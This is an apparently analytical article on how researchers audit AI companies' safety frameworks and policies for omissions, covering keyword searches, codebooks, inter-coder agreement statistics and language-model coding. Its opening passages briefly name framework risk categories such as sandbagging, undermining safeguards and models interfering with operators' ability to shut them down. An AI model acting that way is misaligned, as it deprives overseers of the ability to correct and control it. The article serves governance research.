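A search for "loss of control" in OpenAI's 2025 framework would find nothing and wrongly suggest a gap, since the topic has its own section in the appendix. "Human control" appears three times, once in a passage on preventing a misaligned model from circumventing it. OpenAI's first framework had a single category called Model Autonomy, which the 2025 version splits into three. AI Self-improvement has thresholds and required safeguards, while Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation are "Research Categories", which OpenAI is still studying. Two more Research Categories also concern models that escape oversight: Sandbagging,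 or deliberately underperforming in tests, and Undermining Safeguards.

Widening the search to "control" fixes this, but the analyst then has to read more than twenty occurrences, mostly in phrases such as "security controls", to find the few that are relevant.

Google DeepMind has changed the vocabulary of its safety framework from version to version. The first (Google DeepMind, 2024) had a domain called "Autonomy", according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The second had warning levels for "instrumental reasoning", which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as the point where a model starts to think deceptively. The third, the *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, refers to "misalignment risk". In announcing it, the company described models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations. The description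 uses the same verbs as METR's definition but not the phrase "loss of control". Version 3.1, of April 2026, merges misalignment with the risks of automated AI research, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, by contrast, lists "Loss of Control" as one of three domains of catastrophic risk.

| Framework | Wording | Would "loss of control" match it? |
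|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "human control", "misaligned model", "Undermining Safeguards" | No |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Loss of control" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Autonomy" | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "instrumental reasoning" | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "misalignment risk" | No |
| Meta, version 2 | "Loss of Control" | Yes |

The two OpenAI rows could mislead someone studying change over time. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how its practices meet Californian and European law. The document follows the Code's list of risks, defines loss of control, and describes three tiers of it. A good part of the change was a switch to the regulators' vocabulary, but a keyword count would suggest that OpenAI began to address the risk in 2026.

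Even the documents go by many names. Stelling and colleagues list seven, including "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "safety and security framework". Searching for the phrase "safety framework" would match only two of the seven, while searching for "framework" would match six but miss Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the highest-scoring document in their study.

### Hits that are not coverage

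A keyword search can make the opposite error, counting a topic as covered when the document mentions it only to set it aside, as Cohere's framework does with radiological and nuclear risks.

The word "persuasion" occurs four times in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, each time in a passage explaining that the framework no longer covers the use of AI to manipulate people's views. OpenAI's reasons are that the risk doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that the company handles it through other policies. An analyst who ranked topics by number of hits would place persuasion above "loss of control", which has none, even though OpenAI has planned safeguards against loss of control and removed persuasion from the framework.

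An explicit exclusion differs from silence because it shows readers that the company considered the risk and lets them argue with its reasons. An audit should therefore sort hits into at least three categories: commitments, mentions without a commitment, and explicit exclusions. Words such as "outside", "exclude" and "do not fit" near a hit can flag likely exclusions, but the auditor still has to read the passage.

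A section can also contain less than its heading suggests. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on "harmful manipulation", which overlaps with the old persuasion category, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no tiers like those it sets out for cyberattacks. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. Both topics pass a keyword test, but under a rule that requires a settled threshold, harmful manipulation would fail and loss of control might.

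### How people choose search terms

Analysts tend to trust their own word lists because everyone searches the internet daily. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested that confidence. They described a set of 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" to 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, and let them look at a sample. They asked the participants to list keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, the US health insurance reform, and leave out the rest.

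In the healthcare test, the median participant came up with eight words. The 43 participants together produced 149 different words, and 66% of these appeared on only one person's list. No two lists were the same. Each participant contributed on average more than two words that nobody else had thought of, so a forty-fourth would probably have added a few more. In a second test, on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the median was seven words, and 59% of the words appeared on only one person's list.

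The participants would have immediately recognised most of the words they left out. King and colleagues attribute the failure to recall them to a well-studied feature of memory. Once people have a few items of a set in mind, those items block recall of the others, so trying harder doesn't help much.

The choice of words also changed the findings. King and colleagues used each of the 43 lists on Boston to collect posts, then measured whether their tone was positive or negative. With some lists, the public mood appeared extremely negative, and with others, fairly positive. Leaving out a word biases the result when people who use it tend to hold different opinions from people who use an alternative, as with "marriage equality" and "gay marriage". The same may be true of words for AI risk, since a company that prefers "misalignment" to "loss of control" may also view the problem differently.

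The students were not specialists, and a Twitter post has far fewer words that a search could match than a framework does. AI policy experts would probably do better on frameworks. But the experiment gives no reason to think that one expert's keyword list is complete.

#### Expanding the list

King and colleagues built their remedy on the fact that people recognise words better than they recall them. A computer proposes terms and a person chooses among them. For loss of control, an analyst could apply the method to paragraphs:

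1. Put paragraphs known to be about the topic, such as those under Meta's and OpenAI's headings, into a reference set. Put all other paragraphs into a search set.
2. Train several classifiers, programs that learn to sort text, to tell the two sets apart.
3. Take the search-set paragraphs that a classifier mistakes for members of the reference set. They resemble the known examples, so many of them may be about the same topic.
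4. Rank the words that distinguish these paragraphs from the rest of the search set.
5. Let a person pick the useful words, add them to the search and repeat.

The ranking uses the share of paragraphs in each group that contain a word, rather than the count. A word found in 5 of 10 promising paragraphs and 15 of 50 others is therefore grouped with the promising paragraphs, because it appears in 50% of them and only 30% of the others. King and colleagues also count a text as promising if any classifier selects it, instead of taking a majority vote, because different classifiers detect different aspects of a topic.

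The method needs enough text to learn from. In one test, King and colleagues had 5,909 posts in the reference set, whereas a dozen frameworks might yield a few dozen paragraphs on loss of control. For a corpus that small, a more practical approach is for several people to write keyword lists separately, pool them, and then read every document's headings and definitions for terms nobody thought of.

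A longer list doesn't solve the problem of words that change meaning between fields. In *Text as Data* (2013), a review of automated methods for political texts, Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart warn about this problem in dictionary methods, which score documents by counting words from a fixed list. Words that a general dictionary treats as negative, such as "cancer" or "crude", can be neutral in the reports of a drug maker or an oil company. Grimmer and Stewart therefore urge researchers to validate a dictionary on the texts they are studying. The same problem affects safety frameworks, where words such as "attack", "deception" and "catastrophe" are frequent because the documents are about preventing these things. Even so, keyword counts were worth a tenth of the marks in the formula used to score California's SB 53.

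### What zero hits are worth

Suppose an analyst believes, before searching, that a document addresses a topic with probability *p*. If the search has recall *r* and no false hits, the probability that the topic is present despite zero hits follows the formula for the false share of reported gaps:

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*].

The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. Zero hits multiply the odds that the topic is present by 1 − *r*. If *p* is 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1. A recall of 80% reduces them to 1 to 5, so one reported gap in six is false. A recall of 95% reduces them to 1 to 20, so about one in twenty is false.

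| Probability before the search | Recall 50% | Recall 80% | Recall 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

In the bottom row, a missed passage is more likely than a real omission unless recall is well above 80%. To bring the chance of a false gap down to 5% when *p* is 90%, the search would need a recall of 99.4%, and reading the document is easier than achieving that.

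An analyst can estimate *p* from the share of similar documents that address the topic. To estimate recall, the analyst has to read documents without hits. Suppose 300 of 1,000 laws contain genuine hits and 700 contain none. The analyst reads a random 70 of the 700 and finds the topic in seven. That suggests the search missed about 70 laws, so recall is roughly 300/370, or 81%, and one reported gap in ten is false. If a random sample of 60 contained no missed laws, up to about 5% of reported gaps could still be false, at 95% confidence. With only a dozen frameworks, one person can read every document without hits, so sampling is unnecessary.

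Recall also varies between groups of documents. A list of terms compiled from American company frameworks may find nearly all the relevant passages in those frameworks but a much smaller share in a translated Chinese policy. Averaging recall across both groups would make apparent omissions in the Chinese policy look more certain than they are.

### Published keyword audits

Most published word counts of AI policy documents concern "trustworthy AI", a set of ideals such as fairness and transparency, rather than severe risks. *Never trust, always verify* (2022) took a random sample of 100 statements of trustworthy-AI principles from governments, companies, universities and international bodies. The researchers searched them with regular expressions, which are patterns that can match several forms of a word. Their list has 33 terms:

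- fairness, equity, justice, non-discrimination, bias, inclusiveness, solidarity
- transparency, explainability, interpretability, accountability, responsibility, contestability
- safety, security, robustness, reliability, accuracy, integrity, controllability, privacy
- autonomy, human dignity, human rights, human oversight, human-centric, well-being, beneficence, non-maleficence
- democracy, governance, sustainability, trustworthy

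Each statement contained between 2 and 15 of the 33 keywords, so every statement lacked at least 18. Counting each missing keyword as a gap overstates the omissions, because several terms are near-synonyms, such as "explainability" and "interpretability", and a statement that uses one has little need for the other. Grouping the terms by concept before counting would remove many of the apparent omissions.

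The study reports a margin of error of 8.25 percentage points at 90% confidence. This margin covers sampling error but not search errors. If half of all statements address a principle and the search has a recall of 80%, it would be expected to find the principle in 40% of statements. This ten-point error is larger than the reported margin, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce it.

The list also shows the danger of borrowing search terms. In statements of ethical principles, "autonomy" usually means people's freedom to make their own decisions, but in OpenAI's framework it means a model's ability to act without people. An analyst who reused the list on safety frameworks would find many mentions of "autonomy" and might wrongly conclude that AI companies are very concerned with personal freedom.

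According to Semitsu and colleagues, *Trust Issues* (Toney and colleagues, 2024) quantified how policy and research communities differ in their use of trustworthy-AI terms. These differences matter to an audit because analysts often take their search terms from research papers and apply them to policies.

MIT's more recent *AI Governance Map* also uses a list of terms but replaces the literal search with a language model. Researchers used the model to check whether each of about 1,000 documents in AGORA, most of them proposals from the US government, mentions any of ten technical terms that define which AI systems a document covers. They warn that the model tends to count general language about governance as coverage. A literal search for an unusual phrase would be more likely to report gaps that aren't there.

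### Linguists on silence

Linguists have studied absence in texts for longer than AI policy researchers have. In *Textual Silence and the Discourse of Homelessness* (2002), Thomas Huckin compared newspaper articles on homelessness by subtopic. The analyst lists the subtopics that appear across many articles, then checks which of them a single article leaves out. This is close to comparing a company with its peers, and it has the same limitation, because it can't detect subtopics that every newspaper ignores.

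A keyword search returns zero hits for all five kinds of silence that Huckin distinguishes, so the count doesn't show which kind is present. Some silences are messages in themselves, like refusing to answer a question. Writers also leave out what they assume readers know, what would be tactless or confidential to mention, and what the genre doesn't call for. In the fifth kind, manipulative silence, a writer conceals relevant information for advantage. A framework may omit details of a company's security systems because they are confidential. If a model card never mentions the board of directors, the genre probably doesn't call for it.

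Melani Schröter and Charlotte Taylor's collection *Exploring Silence and Absence in Discourse* (2018) brings together empirical approaches to the subject, including work with large bodies of text. One standard technique in such work is to look for negative keywords, words that are unusually rare in one set of texts compared with another. It makes the analyst ask how many hits to expect before treating zero as remarkable. If peers use a word λ times per 10,000 words, and a document has *N* words, a simple model gives the chance of zero hits as

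e^(−λ*N*/10,000).

A short policy can easily lack a word by chance. Suppose peer companies' policies use "audit" four times per 10,000 words. A 2,500-word policy that gives audits the same attention would contain the word once on average, and would have a 37% chance of not containing it at all. For a 10,000-word policy, the chance is 2%. In practice, words cluster in particular sections, so zero hits are more common than these figures. Analysts should allow for this when they compare companies whose policies differ greatly in length.

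### What a search can establish alone

A search of clean text can by itself settle a claim about wording. Anyone can confirm in seconds that the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lacks the phrase "loss of control". Such a claim holds only for the version searched, and OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

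A search is also reliable for things with only one name, such as a standard, an organisation or a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't. Searching for "42001" is enough to show this, because nobody refers to the standard without its number. A search of two saved copies of Grok 4's model card would also catch the removal of the UK AI Security Institute's name.

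Loss of control, whistleblowing and pausing have no fixed names. If a keyword search for one of these topics finds nothing in a document, somebody has to read the document before the gap is worth publishing.

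## Coding schemes applied by human readers

When people read documents for gaps, they need a codebook so that the scores depend less on who does the reading.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, applied a codebook to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Apple and Palantir. Between July 2023 and July 2024, these companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects ranging from model testing to the security of model weights. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company 0 or 1 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They published a reason for each score, so outsiders can check where the codebook worked and where it reported gaps that don't exist.

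### Writing the codebook

In the White House text, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A coder can't answer yes or no until someone defines "empowering". Wang and colleagues required that a company explicitly mention such a team and that its documents indicate the team has the resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection AI met this standard.

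Small differences in wording can change a score. The paper's main text requires a safety team to have either resources or authority, but the appendix requires both. Inflection received the point because its safety team is allowed to block malicious users and put safeguards in place. The published reason doesn't mention resources, so a coder who followed the appendix might have given Inflection a 0.

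A good codebook entry therefore includes both a question and guidance for answering it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual study of how much AI companies disclose, gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Outside researchers and an advisory board reviewed the indicators.

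Near misses are also worth writing down, because coders disagree most about those. Wang and colleagues include many of them:

| Commitment | What earns the point | What does not | Companies with the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access to model weights | Access limits specific to the weights | Limits on access to data and code | 4 |
| Report safety evaluations | Tests for severe risks, such as weapons or child safety | Tests for toxic language and bias alone | 5 |
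| Share information with governments | A lasting arrangement to share non-public information | Testimony before the Senate | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | A lasting programme on its nature, capabilities, limitations and impact | One-off events and public consultations | 0 |

The codebook also has to define what counts as evidence. Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded press reports and leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship. Both coders had to give a source and a quotation for each score.

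Before the main coding, coders normally try out the draft scheme on a few documents, compare their scores and rewrite the entries that caused disagreement. They should then test the new version on fresh documents, since they may remember what they agreed about the old ones. It helps to set a minimum level of agreement in advance. For example, *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a study from another field, required at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. In a check of 48 items against human coding, two of the three scales passed easily and the third failed with 0.417. The third scale passed a second check, on 24 fresh items, with 0.772.

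Wang and colleagues instead developed their criteria while scoring, as disagreements came up. This fits the criteria to the material, but coders who revise a criterion halfway through already know which companies the change will help, and they have to rescore the companies scored earlier.

### The search and the scores

Wang and colleagues first collected each company's main documents, such as model cards, research papers, safety frameworks and blog posts. They then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to ask what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it linked to. Finally, they compiled the sources for every pair of company and indicator. They reviewed hundreds of documents but warn that the collection is incomplete, partly because companies take pages down or place them deep within their websites.

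OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

The average varies slightly within and between versions of the paper. Wang and colleagues' preprint, last revised in September 2025, gives 53% in the abstract but 52.3% in the text. The conference version gives 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the text. The individual scores in the chart add up to 256 out of 480 points, or 53.3%.

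Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. According to the abstract, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The preprint's charts show an average of 23% and ten companies at zero. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the introduction lists it at 0% and the charts show it at 100%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the first six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The codebook itself explains a small part of this lead, because membership alone earned one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Together these are worth less than 7 percentage points, so most of the lead must have other causes.

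### Gaps that the codebook creates

The scoring of rewards for outsiders who report flaws is a good example of a false gap. Companies had promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues turned the two options into two indicators, so a company that kept the promise by choosing one of them scored 50%.

Inflection set up a new bounty program but lost the second point because it had no existing program to extend. Companies averaged 34% on this commitment. If either setting up a new program or extending an existing one had been enough for full marks, eight of the 16 companies would have scored 100% and the average would have been 50%.

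Coders can also apply a clear rule unevenly. To earn the point for reporting limitations, a company must describe limitations of its own model, not of AI in general. Cohere earned it by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI's o1 system card discusses several safety challenges, but OpenAI got a 0 because the card lacks a "comprehensive description" of the model's limitations, though the criterion doesn't require the description to be comprehensive.

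Strictness varies between indicators too. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, because the coders required a programme to cover all four subjects in the White House text. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but its description covered only the capabilities of AI. Meta, however, needed only its partnerships with two organizations that fight child sexual abuse to earn the point for protecting children, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of such abuse. They say they credited constructive steps where the commitment was vague. That policy is reasonable, but it means that 0s on different indicators don't represent equally large gaps.

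The published reasons also show that the coders gave many zeros even though they had found relevant content. Adobe has 19 zeros. The coders found nothing relevant in ten of these cases, and in the other nine they found something but judged it insufficient. For example, Adobe tests its image generator by attacking it, but doesn't specify which kinds of risk the tests cover.

Publishing a reason for each score also lets readers catch clerical errors. In the charts, Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI, has a point for sharing safety information with other companies, but in the appendix the coders explain why they did not award it. Scale AI's total is therefore 40% in the chart but 37% based on the coders' reasons.

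### Yes-or-no and graded scores

Wang and colleagues defend yes-or-no scoring on three grounds. It breaks a commitment into parts that a coder can decide on, its narrow criteria leave less room for subjective judgment, and the coder has only one threshold to set, between yes and no. They concede that this scoring discards information.

One indicator measures the coverage of red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find weaknesses. The White House text lists five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; the use of tools and physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. A company must cover all five to avoid a 0. Google got a 0 because its tests left out the effects of tool use. Palantir also got a 0 because the coders found no red-teaming.

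A graded scale would separate the two companies. Stelling and colleagues grade safety frameworks on a percentage scale, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* uses six grades from A to F. But each additional grade gives coders another boundary to disagree about. The rubric defines its grades by how far a framework satisfies a criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort matches the stakes. The paper acknowledges that the grades may be hard to tell apart, that scores may be inconsistent, and that needing so many judgment calls may limit the number of people who can credibly do the grading.

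Wang and colleagues suggest a third option, combining many small yes-or-no indicators into a finer score. If each of the five areas had its own indicator, Google might have earned four points out of five. The coders would also have had to find evidence for each area. Anthropic earned the point for full coverage, but the published reason mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. It doesn't mention self-replication or tool use, the two areas over which Amazon and Meta lost the point, though Anthropic may well have tested for both.

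### How weights change a total

An analyst who simply counts points is still choosing weights. With 30 indicators, each counts for 1/30 of the total score, so a commitment with seven indicators counts for 3.5 times as much as one with two.

The alternative is to weight the eight commitments equally. Each indicator then has a weight of 1/(8*n*), where *n* is the number of indicators under its commitment. This lowers the average of the 16 companies from 53% to 49% and reverses the order of Google and Microsoft.

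| Commitment | Indicators | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Labels for AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total, indicators equal** | 30 | **76.7%** | **73.3%** |
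| **Total, commitments equal** | | **72.2%** | **73.5%** |

Microsoft gains when commitments count equally because it has both points for rewarding people who report flaws. Those points make up 12.5% of the total under that weighting, compared with 7% when indicators count equally. The White House didn't rank its commitments, so neither weighting is the correct one. A difference that disappears under another reasonable weighting is too small to support a ranking.

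### Items that do not apply

The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks. Fourteen companies got full marks, but Wang and colleagues disclose that eight of them received the points automatically because their flagship models produce neither audio nor images. The eight companies whose flagship models do produce audio or images averaged about 84%.

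Palantir received the three points for securing model weights in the same way, because the coders didn't consider it a developer of frontier models. This is why its score is 100% in the charts. Without Palantir, the average would be 18%.

According to the published reasons, 36 of the 256 points went to companies for indicators that did not apply to them. An analyst can count such an indicator as satisfied, count it as failed, or exclude it and divide by the number of remaining indicators.

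| Company | Indicators that do not apply | Counted as 1 (published) | Left out | Counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 80% | 77% | 67% |
| Palantir | 7 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Adobe | 0 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Inflection | 4 | 37% | 27% | 23% |
| All 16 companies | 36 | 53% | 50% | 46% |

Palantir scores ten points higher than Adobe in the published results, but lower than Adobe if the analyst leaves out the seven indicators. Yet Adobe makes an image generator, so it had to do something to earn its points for labelling.

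If an indicator doesn't apply to a company, counting it as satisfied makes sense for checking whether the company broke a promise, since a company that makes no images can't fail to label them. Leaving it out works better for measuring what the company has done, as long as the analyst publishes how many indicators remain. Counting it as a failure creates a false gap and has few advantages.

Coders also need a rule for deciding when an indicator applies. Amazon got the point for audio watermarks because its flagship model, Nova, has no audio capabilities. Stability AI got no point for the same indicator, although its flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, generates images. The coders may have been considering the company's other products, but the only published reason is a lack of evidence. A similar question arises for Meta, which got no points for the security of model weights. Meta lets anyone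 download the weights of its flagship, Llama 3.3, so the commitment could matter only before release.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the commitments, which are nearly identical for companies in very different businesses. They recommend that governments tailor future commitments to each company or its role in the supply chain.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of scores on which two coders match before discussion. Wang and colleagues report 363 matches out of 480, or 75.6%, and call this "substantial agreement". They adapted their method from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), whose coders agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 scores. Coders for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which used the same indicators, agreed on 85.3% of 1,400 scores.

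Some of these matches are luck. Two coders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder answers yes. A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

The word "substantial" comes from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. On that scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports a kappa of 0.67, which is substantial. Wang and colleagues apply the word "substantial" to a raw percentage and report no kappa.

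A rough estimate is possible. Suppose that each coder gave a 1 in 53% of cases, the same share as in the final scores. Then

*p*ₑ = 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.502

κ ≈ (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

This would be moderate agreement. The true value depends on how often each coder answered yes at first, which the paper doesn't report. But even if one coder had been stricter in every disagreement, kappa would be only about 0.54. To reach 0.61, the coders would have had to agree on about 81% of the scores.

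The third common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For two coders who answer yes or no about every document, *D*ₒ is the share of documents on which they disagree. The expected disagreement is

*D*ₑ = 2*n*₀*n*₁ / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *n* is the total number of answers from both coders, *n*₀ the number of noes and *n*₁ the number of yeses. *RedactionBench* (2026) has the general version, for documents with different numbers of coders.

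Alpha is more flexible than kappa. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), it is the right measure when there are more than two coders, missing answers or graded scores. With letter grades, it can treat A versus B as a smaller disagreement than A versus F. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) follows the usual convention that coding is reliable if alpha is at least 0.80 and good enough for tentative conclusions if it is at least 0.67. Under the same assumption as before, alpha for the White House study would also be about 0.51, well below 0.67.

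The final scores are probably more reliable than the low initial agreement suggests, because all four researchers discussed every disagreement. The low agreement is stronger evidence that another team using the same codebook might get different results. The two coders initially disagreed on 117 scores, an average of about seven of the 30 for each company. Google's one-point lead over Microsoft is small by comparison. The difference between OpenAI's 25 points and Apple's 4 is much too large for coding disagreements to explain.

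### Why rare topics are hardest

Percent agreement is nearly useless for a topic that few documents address. If 5 of 100 laws mention it, a coder who answers no every time without reading will agree with a careful coder on 95 of them, but kappa would be 0. *RedactionBench* makes the same point about blacking out sensitive words, since someone who marks all text as safe is usually right.

Now suppose that both coders read carefully. Each finds the topic in 5 of the 100 documents, but they agree on only 2:

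| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 2 | 3 |
| **Coder A: no** | 3 | 92 |

The two coders agree on 94 of the 100 documents. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement (0.05² + 0.95²), so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. Alpha is also 0.37.

Published data show the same pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had three people recode texts from earlier studies. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, alpha was below 0.45 even though the coders agreed more than 85% of the time. The coders had no training or trial run, which may also have lowered alpha.

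Kappa is unstable with so few positive cases. If coder A accepted one more of the documents that B accepted, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.52. If A instead rejected one of the two documents that both coders accepted, it would fall to 0.19.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls high agreement with a low kappa an artifact of prevalence, and "not necessarily poor coding". That is true, but in the example the coders' disagreement still makes it hard to tell which laws address the topic. At least one coder found the topic in eight documents, and both found it in only two. The number of gaps is much more certain, between 92 and 98 whichever coder is right about each document.

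The situation reverses when nearly every document addresses a topic and gaps are rare. If each coder reports a gap in 5 of 100 frameworks and they agree on 2, kappa is again 0.37, but now the coders disagree about which companies to criticise. Together they report omissions by eight companies, six of which were flagged by only one coder. An analyst should reread all eight frameworks before naming any company.

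Averaging over many indicators can hide such problems. In the White House study, every company earned the point for reporting capabilities, while at most two companies earned the point on each of five other indicators. Calculating kappa for each indicator wouldn't solve this with only 16 companies. If both coders gave every company a 1, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Listing the number of initial disagreements for each indicator would be more useful, along with whether they arose because one coder had missed a passage or because the coders disagreed about what the rule meant.

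### Settling disagreements

Coders can settle the first kind of disagreement quickly. The coder who answered yes shows the other the passage, and if it meets the rule, the item no longer counts as a gap. The main advantage of having two readers is that each can catch passages the other missed. If each finds 80% of the relevant passages and their misses are independent, together they find 96%.

When coders disagree about what a rule means, they have to discuss it, and the result may depend on who is more senior or more stubborn. They should write the decision into the codebook and apply it to every document, including those they had agreed on.

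Some teams, including Stelling and colleagues, publish only their consensus scores. These may be very accurate, but readers can't tell how much discussion they took or whether another team would have reached the same ones. Leaving out agreement between coders is common in qualitative research. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) cites a finding that only about one in nine qualitative papers reports it.

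Some researchers have a legitimate reason not to report agreement between coders. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* explains, they treat their own interpretation as the research instrument, so a second person has no reason to arrive at the same one. This doesn't apply to studies that use a codebook, and certainly not to those that rank companies. Those studies should report the agreement from before the coders discuss their differences, since the discussion is meant to bring the figure close to 100%.

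Companies can also correct errors. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers sent each company its 100 scores with sources and reasons, and gave it two weeks to object. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers and companies exchanged emails and met by video over several weeks. This review should remove many false gaps, because companies know where their own documents are. It is less likely to remove undeserved points, which companies have no reason to dispute.

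### Counting silence as zero

In the White House study, a company gets a 0 if the researchers find no adequate public evidence, even if it kept its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. They also acknowledge that a company may have good reasons not to publish, since details about how it protects model weights could help thieves, and it may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government.

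They defend the rule by pointing out that the commitments were public and prominent, and that the companies say they support transparency. The rule is also fair in one sense, since each company decides what to publish and so controls its own score. They also argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or business. At least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so some disclosure must be possible.

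These are good arguments for expecting companies to publish more, but weaker ones for treating a 0 as a broken promise. Of the 224 zeros in the charts, only 40 concern public reporting, where not publishing is the failure. The other 184 concern things that companies promised to do, and how strongly a zero suggests that they didn't do them depends on the indicator. A bounty program that nobody has heard of can't attract reports, so silence about one is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. But a program to detect spies among the staff can work without a public description.

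## Automated coding with language models

Scoring 1,000 laws for 24 risks takes 24,000 decisions, or 48,000 if two people code every document. That is too much work for most research teams, so some now have a language model apply the codebook. The model is fast and cheap, but it can repeat the same misreading throughout the collection, whereas two human coders can catch some of each other's mistakes.

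### Privacy policies as a forerunner

Researchers automated the search for missing content before today's language models existed. *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (Amaral, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that checks whether privacy policies contain what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The researchers worked with lawyers from the firm Linklaters to turn the regulation into 56 types of information and 23 criteria. Under one criterion, a policy that relies on people's consent must also tell them that they can withdraw it. Annotators labelled the sentences of 234 policies from the investment fund industry. The researchers developed the program on 186 of these policies and tested it on the other 48.

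The test policies had 334 gaps. The program found 300 of them and reported another 23 that didn't exist, which gives a recall of 89.8% and a precision of 92.9%. A plain keyword search had a recall of 52.3% and a precision of 68.0%.

The keyword search detected 90.1% of the information that the policies contained, but it was poor at finding gaps because it also made 697 false detections, compared with 119 for the program. The word "protect", for example, can refer to data security, a data protection officer or safeguards for transfers abroad. Only three of the 48 policies gave contact details for a representative in Europe, but the keyword search reported such details in nearly all of them, so it found only two of the 45 gaps.

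A false detection can also lead a program to report a gap that doesn't exist. If it wrongly detects that a policy relies on consent, it will check for the right to withdraw consent and report it as missing. Of the program's 40 errors on mandatory requirements, 26 began with content it had wrongly detected.

Some of the 334 gaps may be information the law did not require. Amaral and colleagues assumed in their test that every criterion always applied, but a company needs a European representative only if it is based outside the EU. The representative's identity and contact details account for 90 of the gaps.

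A general language model can follow written instructions instead of learning from hundreds of labelled policies. This saves a lot of work, since Amaral and colleagues estimate that building the automation takes 60–70% of the effort in a project like theirs. But they also used labelled policies to measure their program's errors, and a team using a language model still needs labelled policies for that.

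### The pipeline

An automated audit with a language model typically has five steps:

1. Split the document into sections.
2. Give the model each section with the codebook.
3. Require a word-for-word quotation for every item the model finds.
4. Have the model score each item.
5. Compare a sample of the scores with those of human readers.

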